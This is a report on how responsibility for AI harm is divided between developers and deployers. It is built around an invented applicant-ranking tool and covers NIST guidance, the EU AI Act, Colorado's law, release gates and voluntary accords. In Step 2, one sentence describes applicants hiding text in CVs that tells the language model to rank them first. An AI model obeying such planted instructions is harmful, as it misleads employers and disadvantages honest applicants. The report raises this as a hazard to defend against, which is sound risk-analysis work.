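# Responsible AI development practices, instructions for deployers, and the division of responsibility for harm

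## Developers, deployers and the information that passes between them

Most organisations that use an AI system did not build it. The developer is the organisation that builds a system and supplies it to others, and the deployer is the one that uses it in its own work, such as an employer, a hospital or a bank. Responsible AI development practices are the steps a developer takes to find and reduce a system's risks: testing it, recording its limits, controlling changes to it and acting on reports of failure. Much of that work is wasted if the deployer never learns what the developer found. When the system harms someone, a regulator or a court has to decide which of the two is responsible, or how to divide responsibility between them.

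Suppose a software vendor sells a tool that ranks job applicants. The tool scores each application against the job description and shows recruiters a list with the highest scores at the top. The vendor licenses the tool's language model from a larger AI company. An employer with offices in Denver and Dublin buys the tool to hire customer-service staff. Each round of hiring draws about 4,000 applications, and the recruiters read the 50 ranked highest.

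The vendor knows how the tool performed in testing. Its engineers ran the tool on past applications for accounting and administrative jobs and compared the rankings with the choices of experienced recruiters. The top half of the ranking included nine in ten of the people the recruiters would have interviewed. The engineers also know that the tool gives low scores to people with long career gaps. The vendor also receives complaints from other customers, which this employer never sees.

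The employer's recruiters know that many applicants for these jobs are returning to work after years of caring for children, and that nobody reads past the fiftieth name. The vendor knows neither fact. Its staff think of the tool as a sorting aid, but the way this employer uses it, it rejects 3,950 of 4,000 applicants.

The problems become visible only when someone compares the two sets of facts. A test on the top half of a ranking gives the employer very little information about the top 1.25%, which is all its recruiters read. The weakness with career gaps may have affected few of the accountants in the vendor's tests, but it affects a large share of the employer's applicants. The vendor could have found the first problem by asking how many names the recruiters read, and the employer could have found the second if the vendor had written a list of known limits.

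The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that publishes technical standards and guidance, regards this gap as a general difficulty in managing AI risk. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) notes that developers often lack information about how others may use their systems. Deployers may not recognise that their own use carries risks different from those the developer had in mind. The two may measure risk differently, and the developer may not disclose its method. NIST also warns that people may assume AI systems work well in all settings. This makes a vendor's silence dangerous, because a recruiter who reads no warning may conclude that none was needed.

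Even if the vendor disclosed everything it knew, the employer would still lack some information. NIST notes that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in real use. Some of what the employer needs to know does not exist until its own recruiters start using the tool, so the employer also has to report back to the vendor.

### The roles along the chain

The example has four parties. The AI company that trained the language model is the model developer. It supplies a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many kinds of task and that other companies build into many different systems. The vendor is the system developer, because it turned that model into a product for a particular job. A company in the vendor's position, building its own system on someone else's model, is also a downstream provider. The employer is the deployer. The applicant is the affected person,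 who has no contract with any of the companies and may not know that software ranked the application at all. ("Provider" is the EU's legal term for a developer.)

One company can hold two of these roles. The vendor is both a customer and a supplier, so it has to read the model developer's documents before it can write its own for the employer. If it also uses the tool to hire its own engineers, it is a deployer as well as a developer and has duties towards its applicants.

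Changing a system can also change a company's role, and legislators differ on when it does. Colorado passed a law in 2026 on automated tools that influence important decisions about people. The introduced version, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), counted as a developer anyone who sells or licenses such a tool, makes a component intended for one, or deliberately and substantially modifies other software so that it becomes one. Under that version, a recruitment agency that reworked a general document-sorting program to rank applicants and licensed the result to employers would have become a developer. An employer that made the same changes purely for its own hiring would not, because the bill excluded companies that build for internal purposes and do not supply the system to anyone else. Legislators amended the bill before passing it, so the wording now in force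 may differ.

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI systems, treats the in-house builder differently. Its definition of a provider includes a company that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name for its own use. The Dublin office could therefore have the duties of both a provider and a deployer for a ranking tool built in-house. A governance team has to work out its company's role separately for each system and each place of use, by asking who built the system, who changed it and who relies on the output.

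### What improves safe operation

In section 3.2 of its framework, NIST names four things that improve the safe operation of AI systems:

- responsible practices in design, development and deployment;
- clear information to deployers on how to use the system responsibly;
- responsible decisions by deployers and end users;
- explanations and documentation of risks, drawing on evidence from incidents.

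In the invented case, the vendor designs and tests the tool, so it is best placed to write the information for deployers. The employer decides how many names its recruiters read and what happens to the other candidates. Both companies need to help document incidents. A recruiter may notice and report that the tool ranked a strong candidate near the bottom, but only the vendor can compare that report with those from other customers and correct the documents they all use.

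The items also depend on one another. Careful recruiters cannot allow for a weakness that nobody has told them about, and a clear warning about career gaps does not help if recruiters who receive it still stop at the fiftieth name.

The list has limits as evidence, since NIST developed the framework through workshops and public comment and cites no study in section 3.2 showing how much each item contributes to safety. The section defines safety in terms of danger to human life, health, property or the environment, and a wrongly refused job does not fit that definition well. NIST deals with discrimination elsewhere in the framework, under fairness and the management of harmful bias. The four items still apply to a hiring tool, because an employer needs to know about an unfair pattern of errors for the same reason that a hospital needs to know about a dangerous one.

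Nor does the list settle who must do what. NIST calls it a joint responsibility of everyone involved to decide whether AI is an appropriate tool for a given purpose. That is sensible, but it leaves the vendor and the employer free to assume that the other one has checked. The agency itself regards the question as open. In May 2026 it held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants, and the summary it sent out in November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists clarifying responsibilities across model developers, deployers and users as future work. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the current US administration's name for AI of every kind.)

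The framework is voluntary, and version 1.0, released in January 2023, is still current. NIST says on its *AI Risk Management Framework* page that it is revising the document, but it had not published a new version as of early December 2026. According to NIST, the White House used its July 2025 AI Action Plan to tell the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Section 3.2 mentions none of these subjects, so the four items may well survive. The passages on fairness are closer to these subjects, and an employer with a ranking tool would miss those passages most.

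### Guidance, regulation and claims for damages

Nobody can fine a company for ignoring a voluntary framework. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework does not prescribe how much risk is acceptable, so each organisation sets its own tolerance within legal limits. But an employer buying an AI system can make compliance with a framework binding by writing it into the purchase contract, and a lawyer can present the framework in court as evidence of what careful companies do.

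Regulation binds a company whether or not the company has agreed to it. A legislature sets duties, and a public authority investigates and penalises breaches, often before anyone has suffered harm. In Colorado, for example, developers of automated decision-making tools must give deployers technical documentation that includes each tool's intended uses, known limitations and instructions for use, according to the General Assembly's summary of the enacted text, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Deployers must tell people that they are using such a tool and, after an adverse decision, describe the part it played. The state attorney general enforces these duties, and the act gives individuals no new right to sue over them.

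Under the bill as introduced, a rejected applicant could ask the employer for the tool's name and version and the kinds of personal data it had used. The employer had to answer only as far as the developer had supplied the information, so the applicant would also miss anything the developer left out.

In a private claim for damages, a person who has suffered a loss asks a court to make somebody pay for it. The claimant receives the money, whereas a fine normally goes to the state. A company may satisfy its regulator and still lose in court, or it may break a documentation rule without harming anyone who could sue.

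Such claims often involve negligence, which is liability for failing to take reasonable care, or strict liability, which is liability for harm from a defective product, with no need to prove fault. A product is defective if a flaw in its manufacture, design or warnings leaves it less safe than people are entitled to expect.

Suppose a hospital, rather than an employer, had bought a ranking tool that put urgent patients too low on a list, and the developer had left a known weakness out of the documents. In a negligence claim, an injured patient would argue that a careful developer would have disclosed the weakness. In a strict liability claim, the patient would argue that the tool was defective without the warning, and the developer's general carefulness would not be a defense. The rejected job applicant lost an opportunity but was not injured, and so would more probably rely on discrimination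 law. Colorado's act includes rules on how courts divide fault between developers and deployers in such cases.

### When the main laws apply

| Law | What it covers | Date |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models | In force; enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Compensation for harm from defective products, including software | 9 December 2026 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Automated tools that materially influence decisions on jobs, housing, credit and similar matters | 1 January 2027 |
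| EU AI Act | Listed high-risk uses, including hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act | High-risk AI in products that EU safety law already regulates | 2 August 2028 |

The EU AI Act places its strictest product requirements on the categories of system it classes as high-risk. Older guides give the start dates for these requirements as 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for regulated products, but the EU institutions reached a political agreement in May 2026 to delay them. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) cites the agreement as one sign of a wider concern about over-regulation.

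The invented companies' legal duties start at different times. The model developer already has duties in the EU. Colorado's act applies to the employer's Denver office from the start of 2027. The act covers rankings and employment decisions, and the law firm Ogletree Deakins points out that its definition of a consumer expressly includes job applicants who live in the state. The EU's high-risk requirements apply to the Dublin office's hiring tools eleven months later. The vendor could keep two sets of documents during that time, but it would probably do better to write one set that serves both offices.

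The start date of Colorado's act has looked uncertain for much of the year. The act replaces a broader one from 2024 that never took effect, and in May Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) cautioned that a pending legal challenge by the AI company x.AI might delay the new act as well. On 20 November, however, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave 1 January as the start date and noted that California's rules on automated decisions take effect the same day.

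It is harder to predict how strictly Colorado will enforce its act in the first months. The attorney general's office published draft rules in October and said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the Chamber objects that the attorney general's statement does not bind future enforcement decisions and gives businesses nothing definite to plan around. The Chamber has an obvious interest in delay, but it is right on this point, and a vendor that puts off writing its documentation in the hope of lenient enforcement is taking a risk.

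## Setting the practices a developer must follow before release

The vendor in the invented example sold a hiring tool that its engineers knew had a weakness, because the company's process did not require anyone to act on that knowledge before the sale. The six steps below create that requirement. They run from the first sorting of projects to a staged release, and each leaves a record that someone outside the engineering team can check.

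NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), a chapter of the agency's risk framework, groups the actions for managing AI risk under four functions. Govern covers policies, roles and culture. Map establishes what a system is for, where people will use it and whom it may affect. Measure covers testing and tracking, and Manage covers what the organisation does about the risks it has found. NIST adds that the actions are neither a checklist nor a fixed sequence, so a team that wants to follow a set order must choose its own.

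The EU AI Act makes much of the same work compulsory for high-risk systems from December 2027. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, covers similar practices.

| Step | NIST function | EU AI Act | Matching part of ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sort projects by risk | Govern, map | Articles 6 and 17 | Risk assessment |
| 2. Analyse hazards | Map | Article 9 | Impact assessment |
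| 3. Control data and design | Map, measure | Articles 10, 11, 12 and 14 | Data and design controls |
| 4. Test | Measure | Articles 9 and 15 | Verification and validation |
| 5. Decide at a release gate | Manage | Articles 9 and 17 | Deployment requirements |
| 6. Release in stages | Manage | Articles 12 and 17 | Operation and monitoring |

### What the management standards add

A company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 has shown an auditor that it runs an orderly process. It assesses risks and effects on people, chooses controls from an annex and justifies any it leaves out. But the company also sets its own objectives for AI, so the certificate is weak evidence about any one product.

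The European standard EN 18286 has a narrower aim. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard to support the AI Act, with quality management system requirements for AI providers in any sector. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, the standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026 and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the European Commission published its decision in the Official Journal. Because the standard is harmonised, authorities presume that a developer who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers, chiefly Article 17's duty to run a quality management system.

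An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not enough for a vendor to meet the EU's requirements. Adam Leon Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, reports that in May 2024 the EU's AI Office found the international standard not fully aligned with the AI Act, which left it out of the harmonisation process. The draft European standard defined quality as compliance with the Act. It also included annexes mapping its structure to ISO/IEC 42001, so a certified vendor can reuse much of its paperwork. Even with a perfect quality system, the vendor must still decide how many qualified applicants its tool may miss.

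### Step 1: sort projects by risk

A project should have a risk tier and an entry in the company's inventory of AI systems before it receives a budget. Someone outside the product team should assign the tier, because it determines how much of the remaining work the project must do. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework places both the inventory and the matching of effort to risk under its Govern function.

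In the EU, the law determines part of the sorting. The AI Act bans a few uses, such as software that infers employees' emotions at work without a medical or safety reason. A system on the Act's high-risk list, such as a hiring tool, can be exempt from that category if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task, unless it profiles people. The vendor's tool profiles people by scoring them on their personal data, so it remains high-risk.

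The governance team should require a one-page record stating which decision the system influences, whom that decision affects, how easily they could get a wrong decision reversed, and who approved the tier.

Sorting projects into tiers tends to fail because developers understate what their products do, as the vendor does by calling its product a "sorting aid". It is better to base the tier on what happens to a person when the output is wrong. Tiers also go out of date, so a project should be sorted again when it enters a new market or changes its underlying model.

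### Step 2: analyse hazards in intended use and foreseeable misuse

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the developer to identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when deployers use a system for its intended purpose, and to evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse. The developer can start this analysis with a draft of the intended purpose and settle the exact wording later.

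Analysts can identify hazards by walking through the deployer's working day with someone who does the job. At each point they ask what could go wrong, who would suffer, how likely and how serious the harm is, and whether anybody would notice. An hour with one of the employer's recruiters would have revealed the fifty-name cut-off, and perhaps also potential misuse, such as a manager running current staff through the tool to choose redundancies. Some applicants will also create hazards by hiding text in their CVs that instructs the language model to rank them first. NIST suggests drawing on public incident reports, past uses of similar systems and feedback from people outside the team.

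Developers should have to provide, as evidence, a hazard log in which every entry has an owner, an estimate of likelihood and severity, and a countermeasure. Under Article 9, the developer must first remove or reduce a risk through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for what remains, and also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. If the countermeasure for most entries is "warn the user", the team probably analysed the hazards after finishing the design.

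NIST expects an organisation to know enough by the end of mapping to make an initial go/no-go decision on building the system. The team should meet to make that decision even when the answer looks obvious, because stopping a project wastes the least work before anyone has built the system.

### Step 3: control data and design

Article 10 requires data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. The data must also suit the setting in which people will use the system. The vendor's tests on accounting and administrative jobs are therefore poor evidence for customer-service hiring. The tests also judged the tool against recruiters' choices, so if those recruiters undervalued people with career gaps, a tool that copied their mistake would look accurate.

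Design control means linking each design decision to the hazard log. Article 14 requires that a competent person be able to understand, override and stop the system. For the hiring tool, this could mean showing recruiters the reasons for a score and adding some randomly chosen lower-ranked applications to the list they read. Article 12 requires automatic logs, which are needed to reconstruct later why an applicant was ranked 2,300th. Article 11 requires technical documentation before the system goes on the market.

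The vendor also has to control the language model, which it did not make. NIST asks organisations to map the risks of third-party software and data and to record the internal controls on them. At a minimum, the vendor should use a fixed version of the model and keep the model developer's documents for that version.

A governance team should ask for a data record that gives the data's origin, dates, exclusions and share of each relevant group, along with a log of every change to the system. The data record often fails to mention what data is missing. The change log fails when an engineer swaps in a newer model after testing and the company ships an untested system.

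### Step 4: test, with outside review where the stakes warrant it

Article 9 requires developers to test before release against metrics and thresholds they defined beforehand. Article 15 adds requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. NIST asks for tests in conditions similar to the deployment setting and for a record of any risk the team will not or cannot measure. It also asks that regular assessments involve independent assessors or internal experts who did not build the system.

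The test plan should be dated before the results, because a team that chooses its pass threshold after seeing the results can pass almost any tool. The governance team should also see the results for each relevant group and a sample of individual failures, because an average can hide a group for which the tool works badly.

Under the AI Act, the vendor of a hiring tool carries out its own conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets the Act's requirements, and does not need an outside assessor. Outside review is therefore usually optional. It is worth the money when a wrong output could do serious or lasting harm, when the company lacks the expertise to test the system itself, or when a large contract depends on the result.

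An outside assessor may not be independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes an assessor that accepts a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. If the same firm helped design the controls, its objectivity is also doubtful. Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments and so gains from stricter expectations, but is right to ask who did the assessment, what they examined, and what they left out. The contract should guarantee the assessor access to evidence and the freedom to report unfavourable findings.

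### Step 5: decide at a release gate

A release gate is a decision point at which a system may not ship unless it meets criteria written beforehand. NIST's manage function asks whether a system achieves its purpose and whether deployment should go ahead, and Article 9 requires the developer to judge the remaining risk acceptable. The developer has to supply the numbers. The invented vendor writes two criteria:

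- the tool may miss at most 10% of qualified applicants;
- the selection rate of any group must be at least 0.80 of the highest group's rate.

An applicant counts as qualified if two experienced recruiters who have not seen the tool's scores would both offer an interview. An applicant counts as selected if the tool ranks them in the top quarter of the list.

The vendor then runs the tool on 1,800 past applications for customer-service jobs, 800 from men and 1,000 from women. The top quarter holds 450 people. The recruiters judged 200 of the applicants qualified, and the tool put 184 of them in the top quarter. It missed 16, or 8%, so it meets the first criterion.

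The top quarter contains 240 of the 800 men, a selection rate of 30%, and 210 of the 1,000 women, a rate of 21%. Dividing 21 by 30 gives 0.70. The tool fails the second criterion, so it cannot be released even if its overall accuracy is high.

Of the 16 qualified applicants whom the tool missed, 13 are women, most of them with long career gaps, which suggests that the tool's treatment of those gaps is the cause. With 450 places to fill, the ratio would reach exactly 0.80 if the tool selected 225 men (28.1%) and 225 women (22.5%), so only 15 places would have to go to women instead of men. The vendor has to correct how the tool treats career gaps and then test it again on applications that the engineers have not seen. It cannot raise the ratio by adding points to women's scores, because US federal law forbids employers to adjust employment test scores by sex or race.

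Even a pass would not justify releasing the tool to this employer. Its recruiters read the top 1.25% of the list, which is about 22 people in a test of 1,800 applications. If those were 12 men and 10 women, the ratio would be 0.67, and replacing one man with a woman would raise it to 0.80. A result that depends this much on one person is no basis for a decision, so the vendor must either run a much larger test or restrict the release to employers that read at least a quarter of the list.

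The evidence that this step was done is a signed decision that records the criteria, the results, any dissent and any conditions. Release gates usually fail because teams grant exceptions. For example, someone has promised a customer a date, the results narrowly miss the criteria, and the reviewers approve a "temporary" release with a fix to follow. A team can limit the damage by giving every exception an expiry date and naming an executive who is accountable for it.

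#### Where the 0.80 figure comes from

The figure is a US enforcement convention, often called the four-fifths rule. A California advisory panel on employment testing chose it in the early 1970s as a compromise between members who wanted 70% and those who wanted 90%. Four federal agencies adopted it in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* of 1978. Under the guidelines, agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for one group. A smaller difference can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers. An employer can defend a low ratio by showing that the selection method is related to the job and necessary for the business.

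The legal standing of the 0.80 threshold has weakened. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability, the doctrine under which a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful because of its unequal results. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act still allows private claims on that basis, since an executive order cannot repeal a statute. Courts have never had to follow the 0.80 figure, and many give more weight to statistical significance. EU equality law sets no fixed ratio, so a pass at 0.80 gives the Dublin office no legal protection. The vendor can reasonably keep the number as an internal warning level, but its lawyers should check the current status of the guidelines before anyone cites them to a customer.

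### Step 6: release in stages, with monitoring and the means to withdraw

If the repaired tool passes the gate, the vendor could first run it silently, ranking live applications without showing recruiters the results. One employer could then use it for a single hiring round, while recruiters also read a random sample of low-ranked applications to check whether the tool missed good candidates. General sale would come last. Once the EU's high-risk rules apply, a pilot on real applicants before the tool is on the market will need an approved test plan and the applicants' informed consent.

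Each stage needs written conditions for moving forward and for stopping. To withdraw the tool, the vendor needs an earlier version it can restore, a switch that disables ranking without deleting the employer's records, and a contract that permits suspension. NIST also calls for contingency plans for failures in high-risk third-party systems, so the vendor should plan for the possibility that the model developer retires the model. Duties to report incidents begin after release, and the monitoring has to collect the facts for those reports.

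The best evidence is a record of a drill in which staff switched the tool off and the recruiters carried on without it. Staged releases fail when the vendor moves the product to the next stage based on a schedule rather than the results. They also fail when the deployer becomes dependent on the product. An employer that has cut its recruiting team by half cannot easily go back to reading 4,000 applications, and the vendor will feel pressure to leave a faulty tool running.

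### Who inside the developer answers for risk

Article 17 requires the developer of a high-risk system to have an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff, but it does not say how to divide them. The safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) offers a more detailed structure. It is for developers of the most capable models, which pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk. The chapter might cover the invented model developer, and the vendor can borrow its structure even though the chapter does not apply to it.

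Commitment 8 of the code divides responsibility for risk into four parts.

| Responsibility | Task | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise the company's whole process for managing risk | A board committee or other independent body |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and the response to serious incidents | The executives who run research or product development |
| Support and monitoring | Help the owners manage risk, and check that they do | An executive with no responsibility for research or products, such as a chief risk officer |
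| Assurance | Tell the board whether the process is adequate | Internal audit, with outside auditors where appropriate |

Separating risk ownership from monitoring matters most for a release decision. A head of product who owns the risk cannot dismiss it as the safety team's problem. But the head of product also gains from an early launch, so someone without that interest has to monitor the work.

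The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, interprets the commitment. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which contains the four responsibilities, because that measure most needs clarification. It considers the measure's wording, the surrounding text and related law, and the measure's purpose, then notes parallels in other safety-critical industries and ends with a detailed checklist. Developers must describe how they allocate responsibilities in the safety framework that the code requires. Measure 8.2 calls for the people who hold these responsibilities to have enough staff, money, information and computing power, and Measure 8.3 calls for a healthy risk culture. The resources deserve a governance team's attention because a chief risk officer with no computing budget cannot repeat a test that the product team says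 it passed.

Signing the code is optional, although the report uses the word "requires". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may show compliance with the Act in other ways. A company can use *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) as a starting text. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, wrote it from the perspective of a hypothetical developer and included a section on responsibility for risk.

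Commitment 8 does not name a person who may stop a release. Elsewhere the code allows signatories to proceed only if they have judged the systemic risks acceptable, which makes stopping a duty of the company as a whole. A governance team should give one person the power to stop a release. At the invented vendor, the head of risk can block any release, and only the chief executive can overrule the block, in writing and with a copy to the board member responsible for oversight. Any engineer can ask for a hold. The head of risk must not report to the head of product, or the power to block will not work in practice.

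### The White House Accord

Six large US companies have promised a similar structure. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: internal controls on the capabilities and behaviour of the most advanced models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

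The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

The signed text had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed dates with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The promise about the board is less firm. The companies "will aim to have" a committee meet by the same January date to review compliance, according to the White House, quoted in The Jerusalem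 Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report.

No company appeared to have publicly named its auditor by 6 December, but the deadline was still more than three weeks away, so this does not show a breach. The accord's terms are the larger weakness. Stan points out that the accord sets no date by which auditors must finish, and Desai objects that it does not define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

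The accord will also do little to help an employer choose a hiring tool. Its controls concern dangers such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems, so an auditor could approve all of them without examining any job applications.

### Whether the practices reduce harm, and how long voluntary ones last

There is little direct evidence on whether following a full procedure of this kind reduces harm. No well-known study compares the harm caused by AI developers that do and do not follow one, and such a study would be hard to run because careful companies differ from careless ones in many other ways.

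There is better evidence for individual steps. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, retested three companies' face-analysis products, which had done badly on darker-skinned women in an earlier public audit. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of that audit, and their error rates for that group fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Two companies outside the original audit had error rates of 22.5% and 31.4% for the same group. This is good evidence for testing by group and for outside review. But the audit was public and came after release, and a confidential review before release may put less pressure on a company. The study also measured errors on a test set, not harm to people.

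Requiring a safety procedure may not reduce harm. Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a surgical safety checklist in eight hospitals and saw deaths fall from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients. Urbach and colleagues (2014) found no significant fall in deaths at 101 hospitals in Ontario, where the province had pressed hospitals to adopt such checklists. One plausible explanation is that many surgical teams completed the form without changing how they worked. An AI developer can likewise fill in a hazard log without changing its practices, so a governance team should ask for test results and records of drills as well as signatures.

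Companies may not keep up practices they adopt voluntarily. In July 2023, seven companies agreed to the Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, which included a promise to test their systems for security before release, partly with independent experts. More companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the public conduct of 16 signatories against the full set of promises. The average score was 52% and the highest was 83%. The scores could understate the companies' efforts, since a company may do more than it publishes, but customers cannot rely on work they have no way of seeing.

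Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 is a harder case because the company had made an unusually specific promise. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause the training or release of more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready, but it dropped the commitments to pause unilaterally. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also said that the science of measuring AI risks had not produced the clear thresholds it had hoped for, and that governments had been slow to act. It replaced the old commitments with published safety goals and regular risk reports, and separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

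Critics reply that competition was foreseeable in 2023, and that a promise to pause matters only when pausing would put the developer at a disadvantage. Chris Painter of METR called the change understandable but worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Anthropic may be right about the effects of pausing alone, but its argument still confirms the critics' practical point, since it applies to any burdensome safeguard that a competitor declines to match. Deployers therefore have one more reason to write a supplier's voluntary practices into the purchase contract and to require notice before the supplier changes them.

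## Stating what a system is for and what it is not for

Unless the invented vendor runs a much larger test, it can sell its tool only to employers that read at least a quarter of the ranking. Employers can follow that condition only if the vendor writes it down, so it belongs in the statement of intended purpose, which describes the use a developer supplies a system for. In the EU, the intended purpose also helps determine the developer's legal duties.

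### Writing the statement

A useful statement covers six points:

- the task, including what goes into the system and what comes out;
- the users and the training they need;
- the people affected, who often never see the system;
- the setting, such as the kind of job, the language and the number of applications;
- the decision that the output informs, and who makes it;
- the excluded uses, with a reason for each.

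Explaining the reasons for a limit lets a deployer judge cases that the developer did not list. A manager who reads "customer-service jobs only" may decide that receptionists are close enough. If the vendor adds that it has compared men's and women's results only for customer-service jobs, the manager can see that the tool is untested for receptionists.

The invented vendor's first attempt is a bad one:

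> The tool helps organisations make faster, better hiring decisions. It is a sorting aid and does not replace human judgment. Customers are responsible for using it lawfully.

An employer could take this statement to cover any job in any language, and it doesn't specify how far down the list recruiters should read. The second sentence would not reduce the vendor's legal duties, though the vendor probably hoped it would. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement does not affect whether a system's purpose falls into a high-risk category, and a developer cannot exempt a system simply by requiring it.

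After repairing the tool and passing a new test, the vendor writes a better statement:

> The tool ranks English-language applications for customer-service jobs by how closely they match the job description. Trained recruiters use the ranking to choose whom to interview. They read at least the top quarter and a random sample of the rest. Most other applicants will get no interview, so the ranking affects everyone who applies, including people with long career gaps.

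| Excluded use | Reason |
|---|---|
| Reading less than the top quarter | The tests included too few people at the very top to show whether the tool treats groups equally there |
| Other kinds of job | The vendor has compared selection rates for men and women only on customer-service applications |
| Applications in other languages | The vendor has not tested them |
| Choosing staff for promotion or redundancy | The tool has no information on how people perform at work |

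Even this version does not define "trained" or give the size of the random sample. It also leaves open whether rejecting an application that nobody read is a solely automated decision, which EU data protection law restricts.

An honest statement could also lose the vendor this sale, because a quarter of 4,000 applications is 1,000 and the employer's recruiters read 50. The vendor's sales staff therefore have a reason to prefer a vague statement.

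### Why the wording has legal force

Article 3(12) of the AI Act defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use. The evidence for it is what the provider has put in the instructions for use, the technical documentation, and promotional or sales materials and statements. If the manual limits the tool to customer-service jobs but a salesperson tells a bank that it works for any role, the salesperson's remark counts too. (Courts have met a similar conflict between manual and marketing in claims against Tesla.)

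A system's stated purpose largely determines whether it is high-risk, and a high-risk system's compliance is judged against that purpose. Changing the purpose can also move duties from one company to another. If an employer takes a general chatbot that is not classed as high-risk and uses it to rank applicants, Article 25 of the EU AI Act can make the employer the provider of a high-risk system. Use outside the stated purpose also affects who pays for harm.

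Colorado's test is based on the use a developer intended, documented, advertised, configured or contracted for. The EU definition does not mention configuration. If the invented vendor's engineers build a redundancy template for one customer, they have configured the tool for that use, even if no brochure mentions it. An EU authority would have to find evidence of that intended use in an email, an order form or a technical document.

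A vendor that sells in both places should therefore compare its purpose statement with its advertising, customer contracts and set-up work. The employer should keep the sales slides and ask for any important spoken promise in writing.

### What the Commission's draft guidelines add

The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026. Its recruitment examples show how a small change in a tool's purpose can change the tool's legal category.

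| Tool | Draft classification | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks candidates for recruiters, who can override it | High-risk | The ranking is a primary input to the decision |
| Checks applicants' backgrounds and flags unexplained employment gaps | High-risk | It profiles people and influences who advances |
| Writes a job description and chooses the required qualifications | High-risk | It can affect applicants' prospects |
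| Writes a job description from requirements that a recruiter has set | Exempt | The task is narrow and procedural |
| Puts information from CVs into a searchable database | Exempt | It has no material effect on selection |
| Schedules interviews | Exempt | The task is purely logistical |
| Helps a candidate tailor a CV to a vacancy | Outside the category | The candidate controls it, outside the selection process |

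The developer of an exempt tool must record before release why the exemption applies, and register the tool in an EU database. The European Commission encourages deployers to check the database when they buy a tool, and an employer offered an "exempt" ranking tool should do so.

The rule for systems with many possible uses is stricter. Under paragraph 12 of the draft, a system's intended purpose includes high-risk uses if the developer's documents present it as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses. This applies particularly where those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. The relevant documents include contracts and the usage policy, which lists the developer's forbidden and conditional uses. An exclusion in the terms of service does not help if the advertising or examples promote the excluded use. The European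 Commission wants limits described "clearly, concretely, and coherently" across all materials.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as effectively a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. It notes that many developers of general-purpose AI advertise their products for human resources and recruitment.

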